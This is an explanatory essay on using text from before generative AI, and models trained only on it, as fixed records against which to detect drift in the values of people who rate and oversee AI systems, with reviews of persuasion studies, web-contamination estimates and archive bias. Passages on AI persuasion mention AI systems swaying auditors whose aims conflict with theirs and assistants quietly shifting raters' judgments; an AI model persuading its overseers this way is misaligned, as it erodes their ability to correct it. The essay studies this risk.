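# Text from before generative AI, and models trained only on it, as fixed records of human values

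## What a frozen reference for human values is, and why one is wanted

A frozen reference is a record of human judgment that stops at a known date, so that people can compare later judgments with it. Interest in such records comes from the supervision of AI systems. The companies that build these systems pay people to rate answers, and train later systems on the ratings. Some raters now use AI to help them judge. If that help changes what they regard as a good answer, their ratings won't reveal it, because the standard they apply has changed along with the systems they are judging. Text from before generative AI came into common use should not have been affected in this way, and neither should a language model trained only on such text.

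Suppose a woman rates AI answers for a living, helped by an AI assistant that summarizes each answer's strengths and faults. In her first year, she rejects an answer to a man who asked whether to move his mother into a care home, because it tells him to go ahead without asking what his mother wants. In her third year, she approves a nearly identical answer.

Perhaps she learned from reading hundreds of messages from exhausted carers, and decided that a plain recommendation helps them more than another question. Or perhaps the assistant wore her down by fluently praising such answers every working day, until disagreeing with it no longer seemed worth the trouble. Either way, her ratings show a rejection and later an approval, so nobody can tell from her present ratings alone which happened, and she may not know herself.

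The rater is an *overseer*, a person who judges an AI system's behaviour and whose judgments guide or correct it. Her daily contact with the assistant is *exposure*, meaning contact with AI output that could change a person's judgments. If her move from rejection to approval holds across many answers, it is *value drift*, a change over time in what people judge good, acceptable or important. Drift can be for better or worse. A frozen reference could show that her judgments have changed, and roughly how much, but not whether she had good reasons.

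Her first-year ratings would be a small frozen reference, if her employer kept them. But they cover only the answers she saw, and she was already using the assistant when she made them.

### An archive to read and a model to question

One kind of frozen reference is a pre-AI archive, a body of text from before generative AI was in wide use. The usual dividing line is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A researcher who wanted to check the rater's judgment could search the archive for advice columns, court opinions or forum threads about elderly parents and see what people thought a good adviser should do. People wrote all of this text, but not in reply to the researcher's question, and on some questions they may have written nothing.

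The other kind is a language model trained only on such text. It can respond to the care-home answer or any other new case. Its response is a guess at how text of the period would continue, not something a person of the period said.

Living people who have had little or no contact with AI output (*unexposed people*) are a different kind of comparison. They can consider new cases and explain themselves when questioned, but they are not frozen, because they keep changing with the times.

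A language model learns to predict text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each position, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t, where xₜ is the token at position t. A token adds nothing to this sum if the model gave it a probability of 1, and a lot if the model gave it a very low probability. The result is a *base model*, which has learned only to continue text. Owain Evans points out in a short talk, *Vintage Large Language Models*, that this training teaches a model to imitate text, not to say true things. It doesn't teach a model to say good things either, because the model learns to predict whatever mix of kindness, prejudice and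 boilerplate the text contains.

*Post-training* is the later stage that turns a base model into one that answers questions, often with the help of ratings from people like the woman above. The *cutoff date* is the date after which the builders try to exclude all text from the training data. A model trained from scratch only on text from before a chosen cutoff is a *data-cutoff model*, and one with a cutoff in the distant past is a *vintage model* (Evans's phrase). In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe an example with 13 billion parameters and a cutoff at the end of 1930. They released both a base model and a version post-trained without modern chat transcripts. That precaution matters a good deal for a frozen reference, because post-training on today's ratings would add the values of today's raters to the record.

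### Evidence that AI output changes judgment

All this effort is useful only if the systems overseers work with can influence their judgments, and an experiment close to the rater's situation suggests that they can. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants looked at arrays of twelve faces and said whether each array was more sad or more happy. They then saw the answer of a biased algorithm, which the experimenters introduced only as an AI trained for the task, and could change their own. Participants switched on 32.72% of trials when the algorithm disagreed with them and on 0.3% when it agreed.

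Switching after a disagreement can be sensible, so the 32.72% figure doesn't prove harm by itself. But the researchers had also recorded 150 judgments from each participant before introducing the algorithm. Using that baseline as a small frozen reference, they report that contact with the biased AI increased human bias.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) studied attitudes on public questions, which are closer to values than sad and happy faces are. In two preregistered experiments, 2,582 people wrote about these questions while an AI assistant suggested sentence completions that favored one side. The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, which covered the study when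 *Science Advances* published it in March 2026. In a survey after the task, participants' attitudes had moved toward the assistant's position, and most participants were unaware of the bias. Neither warning people beforehand nor debriefing them afterwards reduced the shift, the lead author says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. These results are the best reason to doubt that the rater could settle her own case by introspection. However, the experimenters biased the assistant on purpose, and a commercial one may be less biased, or not biased in a consistent direction.

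*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible mechanism. People who write with an opinionated assistant stop searching their memory for ideas and instead evaluate and elaborate on the ones on the screen. A rater who sees an assistant's assessment first may likewise check its reasons without producing her own.

The largest of these studies, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI moved them 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who had prepared for hours and stood to win cash prizes.

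The reason the AI won bears on whether people were learning or being worn down. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the experimenters held it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12, and its advantage over the debaters vanished. Across the experimental conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for only 75%. If people had changed their views because they were learning facts, one would expect the number of accurate claims to be the better predictor. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their data can't show whether each claim adds a little, whether more claims make it likelier that one of them persuades, or whether people take a long list as the sign of a strong case. Still, an overseer who spends all day reading long AI assessments full of claims has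 some reason to worry about the last possibility.

Most of the shift faded. When the team followed up with 2,782 of the participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9. This is evidence against the idea that one chat rewrites a person's values, but we can infer less from it about raters who talk to an assistant every day. None of these experiments followed professional raters for years, so any claim about the long-run effect of daily exposure on them is an extrapolation. Hackenburg and colleagues do mention people who audit AI systems as possible targets of persuasion if a system's aims come to conflict with those of its overseers.

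AI has also changed how people talk when they aren't using it. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) tracked words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "intricacies", through 360,445 academic talks on YouTube and 1,407,131 podcast episodes, and found that speakers had picked up the model's vocabulary. People can adopt these words without changing their values or opinions. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews evidence that models' overuse of such words probably began in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the form of post-training in which raters' preferences steer the model. If that is right, a quirk of the rating process spread to the models and then to the speech of the general public.

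### The comparison with low-background steel

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, people on the web began comparing text written before it to low-background steel, which was made before the first nuclear explosions in 1945. Steelmaking forces large volumes of air or oxygen through molten iron, so radioactive particles released by bomb tests in the atmosphere could end up in the metal. The traces make no difference in a bridge or a car, but they matter in the shielding of instruments that count very faint radiation, because a radioactive shield adds its own counts to the measurement.

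*A Historically Significant Shield for In Vivo Measurements* (Lynch, 2007) describes one such shield, a room in Richland, Washington, used to measure radioactivity inside the bodies of workers from the Hanford nuclear site. Its walls, floor and ceiling are steel 30 centimetres thick, cut from the hull of the battleship USS *Indiana*, whose keel was laid in 1939. Over much of the energy range of interest, background radiation inside the room is about a fiftieth of the level outside. According to the Science Museum Group's *battleship steel* entry, the British Museum acquired a plate of battleship steel for similar work around 1950, reputedly from a German warship scuttled at Scapa Flow.

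Demand for the old metal then fell because the contamination faded. Most atmospheric testing ended after the test ban treaty of 1963. Cobalt-60, the usual radioactive contaminant in steel, has a half-life of 5.3 years, so only about a thousandth of it remains after 53 years. Sandia National Laboratories' *60Co Contamination in Iron and Steel* (2013) no longer counts fallout as a significant source. New steel is now clean enough for all but the most sensitive instruments.

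Even in steel, fallout may explain less of the contamination than the familiar story suggests. Sandia National Laboratories traces much of the cobalt-60 to pellets that furnace operators embedded in brick linings to monitor wear, and to scrap that carried radioactive material into new batches. An earlier study by Rodriguez-Pasqués, Steinberg and colleagues (1972), *Low-Level Radioactivity Measurements on Aluminum, Steel and Copper*, found little sign of fallout in samples of known age, including pieces of railway rail stamped with the year. The yearly averages showed no jump in the fallout years, and steel from Argentina, where fallout was five to ten times lower, had similar levels to the rest. The team concluded that the contamination was probably natural.

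That result is a warning for anyone who compares old judgments with new ones. People changed their minds about many things long before chatbots, so a difference between judgments from 2015 and 2026 does not show that AI caused the change. Dated samples are useful because they let researchers check whether a change began when its suspected cause did, as the team could with the rails.

In other respects, contamination is a worse problem for text than for steel. Text doesn't decay, so an abstract that a model rewrote in 2024 will read the same in 2074. The persuasion experiments found that the effect of a single conversation fades, but chatbots are still in use, while nuclear bomb tests have mostly stopped. Contaminated scrap is a closer parallel than fallout, because a person who picks up a phrase or an opinion from a chatbot may pass it on in sentences she writes herself, and others may learn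 it from her. An opinion can also gain strength as it circulates, whereas the cobalt in scrap loses half its radioactivity every 5.3 years.

AI's influence on text is also harder to measure than radioactivity in steel. A physicist can test a single piece of metal. *Measurements of 60Co in Massive Steel Samples* reports cobalt-60 measurements of sixteen pieces of steel from Hiroshima, made in an underground laboratory and precise enough to refute earlier readings 10 to 100 times higher than computer models had predicted. For text, there are good estimates only for large collections. An analysis of more than 15 million abstracts in PubMed, the index of biomedical research, implies that at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts were run through a language model, and another puts the share of modified content in computer science papers at 22%, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal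 Model?*. These estimates show that AI leaves a measurable trace in text, but they don't identify which abstracts were affected, and they rely on wording. If the rater takes a view from her assistant and writes it down in her own words, counting the words that language models favour won't detect it. Archives therefore depend on reliable dates to rule out AI influence, as physicists depend on radiation detectors to test steel.

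The comparison fails most seriously over what the old material is for. Physicists want pre-war steel because it lacks radioactive contamination, so a plate from a battleship works as well as one from a bridge. With an archive, people want the contents, and the rater's employer would learn nothing about care homes from a collection of chemistry abstracts, however clean. Radiation from a detector's own walls is also always a fault, whereas some of what people take from AI may be true and worth knowing, so text without AI influence is not automatically better guidance.

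### Where the proposal comes from

The steel comparison is about keeping human text clean. Using that text, or a model made from it, to check the values of the people who oversee AI is a further step. Work on these models mostly leaves that step implicit, though Evans comes close to it. He asks where "gold standard" examples could come from for training and testing AI systems that help people form accurate beliefs. He names three sources: current humans who rate a system's output, algorithms that can compute the right answer, and historical data, which vintage models are trained on. A frozen reference for overseers would use the historical data to check the current humans. Evans does not suggest this, and his talk does not discuss raters whose standards shift. Levine and colleagues also want their 1930 model for other purposes, namely forecasting, tests of invention and the study of how models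 generalize.

A model's value judgments are also harder to check than its forecasts. Evans imagines a model with a 2019 cutoff that predicts the course of the pandemic as evidence comes in, and anyone can score those predictions against what happened. No later event can settle whether the same model's opinion of the care-home answer is right. If its opinion differs from the rater's, someone still has to work out which opinion, if either, has better reasons behind it.

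## Text archives from before generative AI and how clean they are

Anyone who wants to compare the care-home rater's judgment with older text has to find such text and be reasonably sure it is as old as it looks. Finding it is easier than confirming its age. In March 2023 the programmer John Graham-Cumming set up lowbackgroundsteel.ai, named after the steel comparison, to catalogue sources of text, images and video from before the explosion of AI-generated material, which he dates to 2022. He first mentioned the site on his blog in June 2025, when he also asked readers to send him more sources.

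The catalogue lists collections that people made for other reasons. They include a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022 and Project Gutenberg, a free library of e-books that are mostly old enough to be out of copyright. Another is the Arctic Code Vault, a snapshot of public software that the code-hosting company GitHub took in February 2020 and stored on film in a disused mine on Svalbard. The vault would be very hard to tamper with, but software is a poor record of how people make decisions such as whether to move a parent into a care home.

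Common Crawl and Institutional Books are larger and more useful. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, has saved snapshots of the publicly accessible web since 2008, now about once a month. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) covers the 71 snapshots published from January 2019 to August 2026, which hold an average of about 1.6 billion pages each with at least 500 characters of main text. The snapshots include advice columns and personal sites but not pages behind a login, which excludes a lot of social media. Institutional Books contains the text of nearly a million out-of-copyright volumes from Harvard's library, so it is a good source for very old opinions but a poor one for what people thought in 2015.

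### The end of wordfreq

Graham-Cumming also lists wordfreq, a free database of how often people use each word in more than 40 languages. Robyn Speer built it from social media, Wikipedia, news, books and web text, and its data stop at 2021. Speer writes in *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, "I don't think anyone has reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans." For example, ChatGPT made the overall frequency of "delve" rise about tenfold. The older data also contained spam, but Speer found it manageable and often identifiable, according to Research Live's *Language research project ceases as generative AI has ‘polluted the data’*. Text from a language model is harder to remove because it looks like ordinary writing.

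Contamination was only one of Speer's reasons for stopping work on wordfreq. Twitter ended free access to its data in February 2023, and Reddit began restricting access two months later. Speer also didn't want to work on anything that people might confuse with generative AI, now that anyone who collects text in bulk is likely to be training a model on it. So even a perfect AI detector would not have brought wordfreq back, and anyone who tries to build a new archive of human opinion today will face the same limits on access to data.

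### Machine-written text before 2022

People did not write all of the web text that predates generative AI. Site owners have used free automatic translation for years, so a page may be a machine translation of something a person wrote in another language. On Wikipedia, a program called Lsjbot created millions of short articles in Swedish, Cebuano and Waray, mostly about species and places. Years before ChatGPT, people compiling web text for language research kept finding spam, such as pages about hair care that repeated the same few sentences in different orders. A person had written each sentence, and the pages read as respectable English until a reader noticed how many of these pages there were.

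Most of this matters little for a record of values. Lsjbot's articles contain no opinions on topics like care homes, and a badly translated advice column still contains a person's advice. Spam is more of a nuisance because anyone counting how often people express an opinion may count the same marketing sentence a thousand times. Removing near-duplicate pages fixes much of this problem.

Language models wrote very little of the web before 2022. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and its successor GPT-3 produced some pages, but few people used these models. Visokay and colleagues ran 20,100 random pages from snapshots made before January 2022 through Pangram 4, a commercial AI detector, and it flagged two. This is strong evidence that the older snapshots contain very little chatbot-style prose. It isn't evidence about Lsjbot or spam, because the detector is designed to recognize language-model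 writing, and it might also miss some of GPT-2's cruder text.

### Which date counts as "before AI"

The usual cutoff, ChatGPT's release in November 2022, keeps nearly everything people wrote online before chatbots became popular, including their arguments about the pandemic. But it also keeps text that a small number of people generated that year with GPT-3 and its immediate successors. Visokay and colleagues end their clean period at the start of 2022 because the GPT-3.5 models came into circulation that year. Speer's data stop at about the same point. Moving the cutoff back eleven months loses little human writing and removes most of the doubt about whether a model wrote the text.

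A stricter researcher might use only text from before GPT-2, with nothing later than 2018. That excludes practically all text from modern language models, though machine translations, Lsjbot articles and spam remain. For the rater's employer, the earlier cutoff would be a bad choice, because only two of 20,100 pages from 2019 to 2021 were flagged, so it would remove very little model text and lose three years of human judgment. Those years include 2020, when families who couldn't visit their parents in care homes had a great deal to say about what the homes owed them.

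One argument for an even earlier cutoff is that software influenced people long before it could write for them. Recommendation algorithms determine which posts and videos people see, and search engines determine which pages they find. A commenter in a forum discussion of *Why wordfreq will not be updated* argues that the web was already polluted by people writing for Google, with single-sentence paragraphs and repeated keywords. That is an opinion about style and doesn't show that anybody's values changed, but a feed that favours angry posts could plausibly affect what its readers find acceptable.

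This boundary has no obvious date because search engines, social media feeds and video recommendations arrived at different times and reached different people. A cautious cutoff around 2000 would exclude almost all social media and most of the web. The remaining text would still reflect the influence of newspaper editors, advertisers and governments, who also choose what people read. The cutoff would also leave more than two decades of ordinary moral change between the archive and the present.

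The right cutoff date therefore depends on which influence the reader is worried about. The end of 2021 seems best for an overseer whose AI assistant may be gradually weakening her standards. Someone who suspects that recommendation algorithms had already changed people's standards by then could also keep an older archive and check whether the two differ.

### How much text AI has written since

Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of the pages in the August 2026 snapshot contain text that a language model wrote or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

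The team got these figures by running AI detectors over 5.1 million pages and correcting for the detectors' mistakes. Suppose that a share p of all pages contains AI text. The detector catches a share s of those pages, and wrongly flags a share e of the human ones. The share of pages it flags is then

f = p·s + (1 − p)·e,

and rearranging gives the true share:

p = (f − e) / (s − e).

The team's full model builds on this by combining two detectors and letting their error rates vary with things like language and type of site. They estimated e mainly from pages saved before 2022, where practically every flag is a mistake, and estimated s from collections of text they knew AI had written.

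The main detector, Open Pangram, wrongly flagged as AI-written 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. It caught about 72% of wholly AI-written English text and 36% of AI-written text in other languages. The other detector did little better than chance on real web pages. Much of the labelled AI text came from 2023 models, and a change in how well the detector catches text from newer models would look the same in the data as a change in the amount of AI text. The reported 95% interval, 22.9% to 24.4%, looks too narrow given these problems.

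In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) also used Open Pangram to check 490,000 English pages from the same archive. They found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of pages in July 2026, while Visokay and colleagues' figure for English-only pages a month later is 32.8%.

Visokay and colleagues rightly object that the lower figure is a raw count of flagged pages, uncorrected for the detector's errors, but those errors don't explain a gap this wide. According to the methodology from the Pew Research Center, where Bestvater works, the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Putting f = 0.10, e = 0.01 and s = 0.72 into the formula gives about 13%. The result would reach 33% only if the detector caught just 28% of AI pages.

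The two teams must have used the same tool differently. Bestvater and colleagues set their threshold for counting a page as AI-written so that their results would match a commercial version of the detector, which may have made them less likely to flag a page. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text, which may have raised the share they flagged. Until someone reconciles the two figures, it is safest to say that by the summer of 2026 AI had written or helped write between a tenth and a third of English web pages.

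Both figures cover all the pages a crawler finds, including ones that have been online since 2009. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on 35%, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and those may not be typical. Dolezal and colleagues, whom both teams cite, also found about 35% among new pages in the Internet Archive. Graphite (2026), in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, looked only at English pages marked up as articles and estimated that nearly half are mainly AI-generated. Graphite sells search optimization, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

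| Source | Text examined | Share with AI text | Correction for detector errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Web pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% | Wrong flags and misses |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only web pages, August 2026 | 33% | Wrong flags and misses |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English web pages, July 2026 | 10% | None |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English web pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% | None |
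| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages in the Internet Archive, mid-2025 | 35% | None |
| Graphite | English articles, early 2026 | Nearly half | Wrong flags only |

AI text is much more common on some kinds of site than on others. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it appears on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .gov and .edu pages. It is most common on sites that few others link to, such as those of small businesses and private individuals. Russell and colleagues, whom they cite, found AI use in about 9% of 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025, mostly in small local papers.

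*Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) reports earlier estimates that AI generated more than 5% of new English Wikipedia articles and roughly 40% of news contributions on Medium and Quora. For Reddit, the figure is about 2.5% of 982,000 posts, but those posts date from January 2022, before ChatGPT existed, to July 2024. Detectors are also unreliable on very short passages. So there is no good current estimate for the brief replies in which many people give strangers advice about family problems.

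Filtering AI pages out of newly collected text would still leave some behind. On the higher estimate, a third of the English-only pages from August 2026 contain AI text. If Open Pangram catches 72% of those pages and wrongly flags 4.5% of the human ones, about one in eight of the pages left after deleting everything it flags will still contain AI text. The filter will also have removed some human pages that read like a chatbot's writing.

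A detector also can't establish for certain whether a single page was written by AI. When the Pew team ran a commercial version of Pangram on 62,370 of its pages, the results matched those of the team's other version on 96% of them. Most of the pages were human-written, though, so two detectors would agree on most of them by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the case was still unresolved when Visokay and colleagues described it.

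### How an old archive can go bad

People can alter old text, often for innocent reasons. The owner of an advice site may ask a chatbot to polish a column from 2015 and leave the original date on it. A publisher may reissue an old book with an AI-written preface, and a careless collector will date the whole volume to the first edition. A library may use new software to repair garbled transcriptions of its old scans. If that software includes a language model, it may replace a smudged word with a word that is likely in modern text, making the transcription easier to read but less faithful to the original.

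The date on a web page is weak evidence of when its text was written. *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* warns that people can easily change date stamps, whereas those who collected their data before 2022 have a set that is almost guaranteed to be clean. A column dated 2015 might contain sentences added last week. But if Common Crawl saved the page in 2019, the saved text existed by then, even if the owner has since changed the live page. The capture doesn't show when the author wrote the column, but a pre-AI archive only needs to know the latest possible date.

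Archivists can check whether anyone has changed a saved copy by using a *checksum*, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file's contents. With a modern method such as SHA-256, changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to alter a file while keeping its string the same. If a library published the checksum of its collection in 2021, anyone can compute it again today and compare the two.

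The library should publish the checksum somewhere it doesn't control, because otherwise someone who can rewrite the archive could rewrite the checksum too. Computing a checksum for each document, as well as one for the whole collection, would keep a single damaged file from casting doubt on the rest.

A checksum can only show whether a file has changed since the checksum was published. One that a library computes in 2026 for a file labelled 2015 can't show whether the file changed in the eleven years in between. It also can't show that the text was clean in the first place.

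Independent copies can help show whether an archive has been altered. If three institutions downloaded the same snapshot in 2020 and their copies still match, then probably nobody has altered the text since, because they would have had to change all three copies in the same way. Three copies of a single download from last year are no better evidence than one. Common Crawl is fairly well suited to this check, because AI developers were training models on its snapshots before 2022 and some of them presumably still have their copies. For scanned books, the equivalent precaution is to keep the page images and the first transcription alongside any improved one.

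### AI answers in surveys and paid ratings

Surveys and paid ratings are in some ways a better record of values than web pages, because people answered a definite question. Since 2022, however, people paid to answer may have used a chatbot instead. In June 2023, Rickard wrote in *The Low-Background Steel of AI* that workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks such as labelling data, were already using language models to do their work, though he gave no figures.

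Scientific peer reviewers do a similar job to raters, judging whether papers are good enough to publish. According to one estimate in *Machines in the Crowd?*, language models may have produced 6% to 17% of reviews at leading machine-learning conferences. Russo and colleagues, cited by Visokay and colleagues, report that AI-assisted reviews raised papers' scores and their chances of acceptance. If that is right, AI changed the reviewers' verdicts as well as their wording, and a rater's employer has to worry about the same effect on ratings.

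Reviews are long enough for a detector like Open Pangram, which needs at least 50 words, but raters mostly just click "approve" or "reject". No detector can tell a click that follows an assistant's advice from one that follows an hour's thought. An employer could watch people as they work, or have them rate answers in a room without a chatbot. Both are expensive, and neither removes the influence of the chatbots they use at home. Ratings and survey answers from before 2022 don't have this problem, but they often exist in only a few copies on a company's or university's own servers, and nobody can collect them again if those copies are lost.

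## What archives record of human judgment, and whose

An archive free of AI text can still contain little that would help the care-home rater's employer. The company wants to know whether people in 2021 thought a good adviser should ask what the mother wants before telling her son to go ahead. Some people expressed a view while writing about something else. Others answered survey questions about ageing parents, or judged a family that a stranger had described. These records support different conclusions, often about different people.

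### Passing remarks, survey answers and verdicts on set cases

Archives hold mostly novels, newspapers and forum posts, whose writers were not answering a researcher's questions. If the sisters in a novel stop speaking to their brother after he moves their mother into a home, we learn what the novelist expected readers to find believable. That can be a better guide to what people took for granted than their answers to a direct question, because the novelist had no interviewer to impress. But writers also chose their subjects, and if nobody wrote about a topic, people may have agreed on it, not cared about it, or been afraid to publish their views.

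Researchers can still learn a lot from such material. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth report on a Zurich workshop where Ash and Xue presented a way to classify old proverbs by the values they express, such as individualism or a strong work ethic. Cummins and Noble extracted religious language from British wills written between 1300 and 1850 and tried to separate sincere from nominal religion. This is difficult because a will may open with a pious formula that the person making it never thought about. The same problem arises with a care home brochure that promises to put residents' wishes first.

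Surveys avoid the problem of silence by asking people for their views. Gallup has polled Americans since 1935, the General Social Survey has interviewed samples of American adults since 1972, and the World Values Survey has covered a growing number of countries since 1981. According to *Impressive Words*, a study of Congress's language and its popularity, Gallup asked at least 1,000 randomly selected adults in 198 of the 227 months from January 1996 to November 2014 whether they approved of the way Congress was handling its job. It weighted the answers to match the census and to make up for people who didn't respond. Approval averaged 33%. A simple random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so a poll like this supports a claim about American adults in general, which no amount of newspaper text can do by itself.

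However, survey answers contain very little detail. Gallup's question allowed only approval or disapproval, so people who found Congress mildly annoying gave the same answer as people who despised it. Surveys also cover only what somebody thought to ask. The General Social Survey has asked since the 1970s whether it is a good idea for older people to share a home with their grown children. The World Values Survey has more recently asked whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. Both questions are close to the rater's case, but neither is about what an adviser should do.

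A third kind of record, in which many people judge a case described to them, most resembles her job. The best-known example is the Moral Machine, a website that opened in 2016 and asked visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. It collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors chose to take part, and those who gave their details were mostly young, male and college-educated, so a country's results reflect the people who visited the site more than its whole population. Choosing between pedestrians is also very different from advising a worried son.

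The ETHICS dataset, released in 2020, has more than 130,000 examples that cover justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality. Paid online workers wrote and labelled many of them. The dataset deliberately leaves out ambiguous dilemmas, so it mostly records what English-speaking online workers found obvious. That makes it good for detecting gross changes in an overseer's standards. But it leaves out cases like the care-home answer, because reasonable people could disagree about them.

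Forum verdicts cover messier cases. On the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a conflict in their own lives and strangers decide who was in the wrong. Scruples, a dataset also from 2020, contains 32,000 of these stories and 625,000 verdicts. If the rater's employer could find a story there about a son who moved his mother against her wishes, the verdicts would be more useful than any survey. But they would come from people who enjoy judging strangers, had heard only the son's side, and could read one another's comments before deciding.

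### From a count of newspapers to a claim about people

Thierry Poibeau argues in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (2026) that a language model trained on historical text models the structure of the surviving text, which literacy, genre and preservation have biased, and does not simulate past minds or populations. To keep researchers from reading too much into these models, he proposes a "validity ladder" that separates textual, discursive and population-level claims. His argument applies equally to searching the archive without a model, because the bias is already in the text.

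Suppose a researcher searches digitized newspapers from 1910 for articles on mixed bathing (men and women swimming together) and finds that they often called it indecent. At the lowest level, the textual one, her claim is only about those newspapers. She needs to know how many articles mentioned mixed bathing without calling it indecent. She has to discard reprints, because one agency story may appear in forty papers. She also has to check that the writers meant it and weren't, for example, quoting a bishop to mock him.

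Software can't yet do that last check reliably. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) compares a recent language model's labels for emotion and irony with hand-made labels for paragraphs from seventeenth-century English books. The model missed historical context and misread the writers' positions. English from 1910 should be easier, since the paper finds that a classifier's accuracy falls steadily as the language becomes more archaic. But the paper cites evidence that models with precision above 90 or 95% can introduce enough bias to reverse the sign of a statistical relationship. This can happen when the mistakes are concentrated in one group of texts. For example, if liberal newspapers joked about bishops more than conservative ones did, a model that misses jokes would make the liberal newspapers look prudish.

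The discursive claim is that people who discussed mixed bathing in public in 1910 commonly treated it as indecent. To test it, the researcher needs sermons, council minutes, magazines and novels as well as newspapers, and she needs to look for writers who disagreed. Genre matters because conduct that a manners book called disreputable may already have been normal in fiction, as Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Chronologic*, a test of how well language models represent English writing from 1831 to 1930. How an article argues is also evidence. A writer who calls mixed bathing indecent without arguing the point expects readers to agree, while one who spends three columns on it probably expects resistance.

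One of Underwood and colleagues' test questions shows how a narrow collection can mislead. It asks how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India. A government commission wrote in 1882 that his advocacy of English had been decisive. Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist and historian, wrote in 1922 that Indians themselves had led the way, and that the Hindu College existed long before Macaulay's famous minute. A researcher with only official reports would find the commission's view and might assume that everyone shared it.

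The population-level claim is that most people in 1910 thought mixed bathing indecent. More articles of the same kind won't establish it, for a reason that a little algebra makes clear. Let p be the share of adults who disapproved. Let a be the chance that an adult who disapproved left a text on the subject in the archive, and b the same chance for an adult who didn't. If nobody left more than one text, the share q of archived texts that disapprove satisfies

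q / (1 − q) = [p / (1 − p)] × (a / b).

If 30% of adults disapproved of mixed bathing, and they were nine times as likely as other adults to leave a text about it, then 79% of the texts would condemn it. Finding ten times as many texts would not change that percentage. *Towards Computational Historiographical Modeling* points out that linguists treat a body of text as a statistical sample of a language, but that historical collections typically are not samples of this kind.

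To recover p, the researcher has to learn a/b from somewhere other than the texts she has counted. Gallup's polls didn't begin until 1935, so for 1910 she would have to use records of what people did. She could find out how councils voted on mixed bathing, how many people went to the beaches that allowed it, and what working-class swimmers told interviewers in old age. Even these are indirect evidence, because people do things they half disapprove of, and going to a mixed beach shows only that someone didn't object enough to stay away.

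Göttlich and colleagues hope that models trained only on old text will let researchers extend measures of attitudes back to times before surveys. They also report a warning from Ahmad, another workshop participant, that such models reflect which archives survived, which of those were digitized and which languages dominate. The algebra supports Poibeau's caution, because a model trained on the 1910 newspapers would learn to predict the 79%, and making it larger or more accurate would only bring its predictions closer to that wrong number.

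Historians have criticized talkie, the 1930 model described earlier, for inviting users to treat its output as evidence of what a whole population believed. In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) quote output from talkie in which a woman "is inferior to a man intellectually". They object that a casual user has no reason to doubt that this was a broadly accepted view of the time, when in their opinion it was held largely by the white elite. Their objection to the interface is fair, but "largely by the white elite" is also a claim about the whole population, and they offer no evidence for it. Perhaps most farm labourers of 1930 thought the same and never published it.

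### What decides whose judgments survive

Literacy, access to publishing, censorship, preservation and digitization all affect whose judgments an archive contains, and each can favour people who held one view over people who held another. These effects multiply, so several mild biases can produce a severe one. If each of the five favoured disapproving people by only 1.5 to 1, those people would be 7.6 times as likely as approving people to appear in the archive.

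Whose judgment an archive records depends first on literacy and access to publishing. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), surviving collections over-represent literate and well-connected groups, and contain less evidence about everyday speech and marginalized people. To compensate, Underwood and colleagues started with a random selection from Institutional Books, the Harvard collection, and added books by women, the autobiography of a man born into slavery, and English-language books published in cities such as Bombay, Dublin and Tokyo. The resulting 187 texts represent more points of view, but not in the proportions in which people held them. The researchers accept that published writing disproportionately reflects elite experience, and that testing a model of people picked at random from the streets of 1850 would be very difficult.

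Illiteracy keeps fewer people out of an archive that ends in 2021, since most adults in rich countries could post something online. However, the mother in the rater's case probably didn't. Sons and daughters write most of the forum threads about moving a parent, and people with advanced dementia write almost none. The employer could collect thousands of threads and still have little idea what the people who had to move thought about it.

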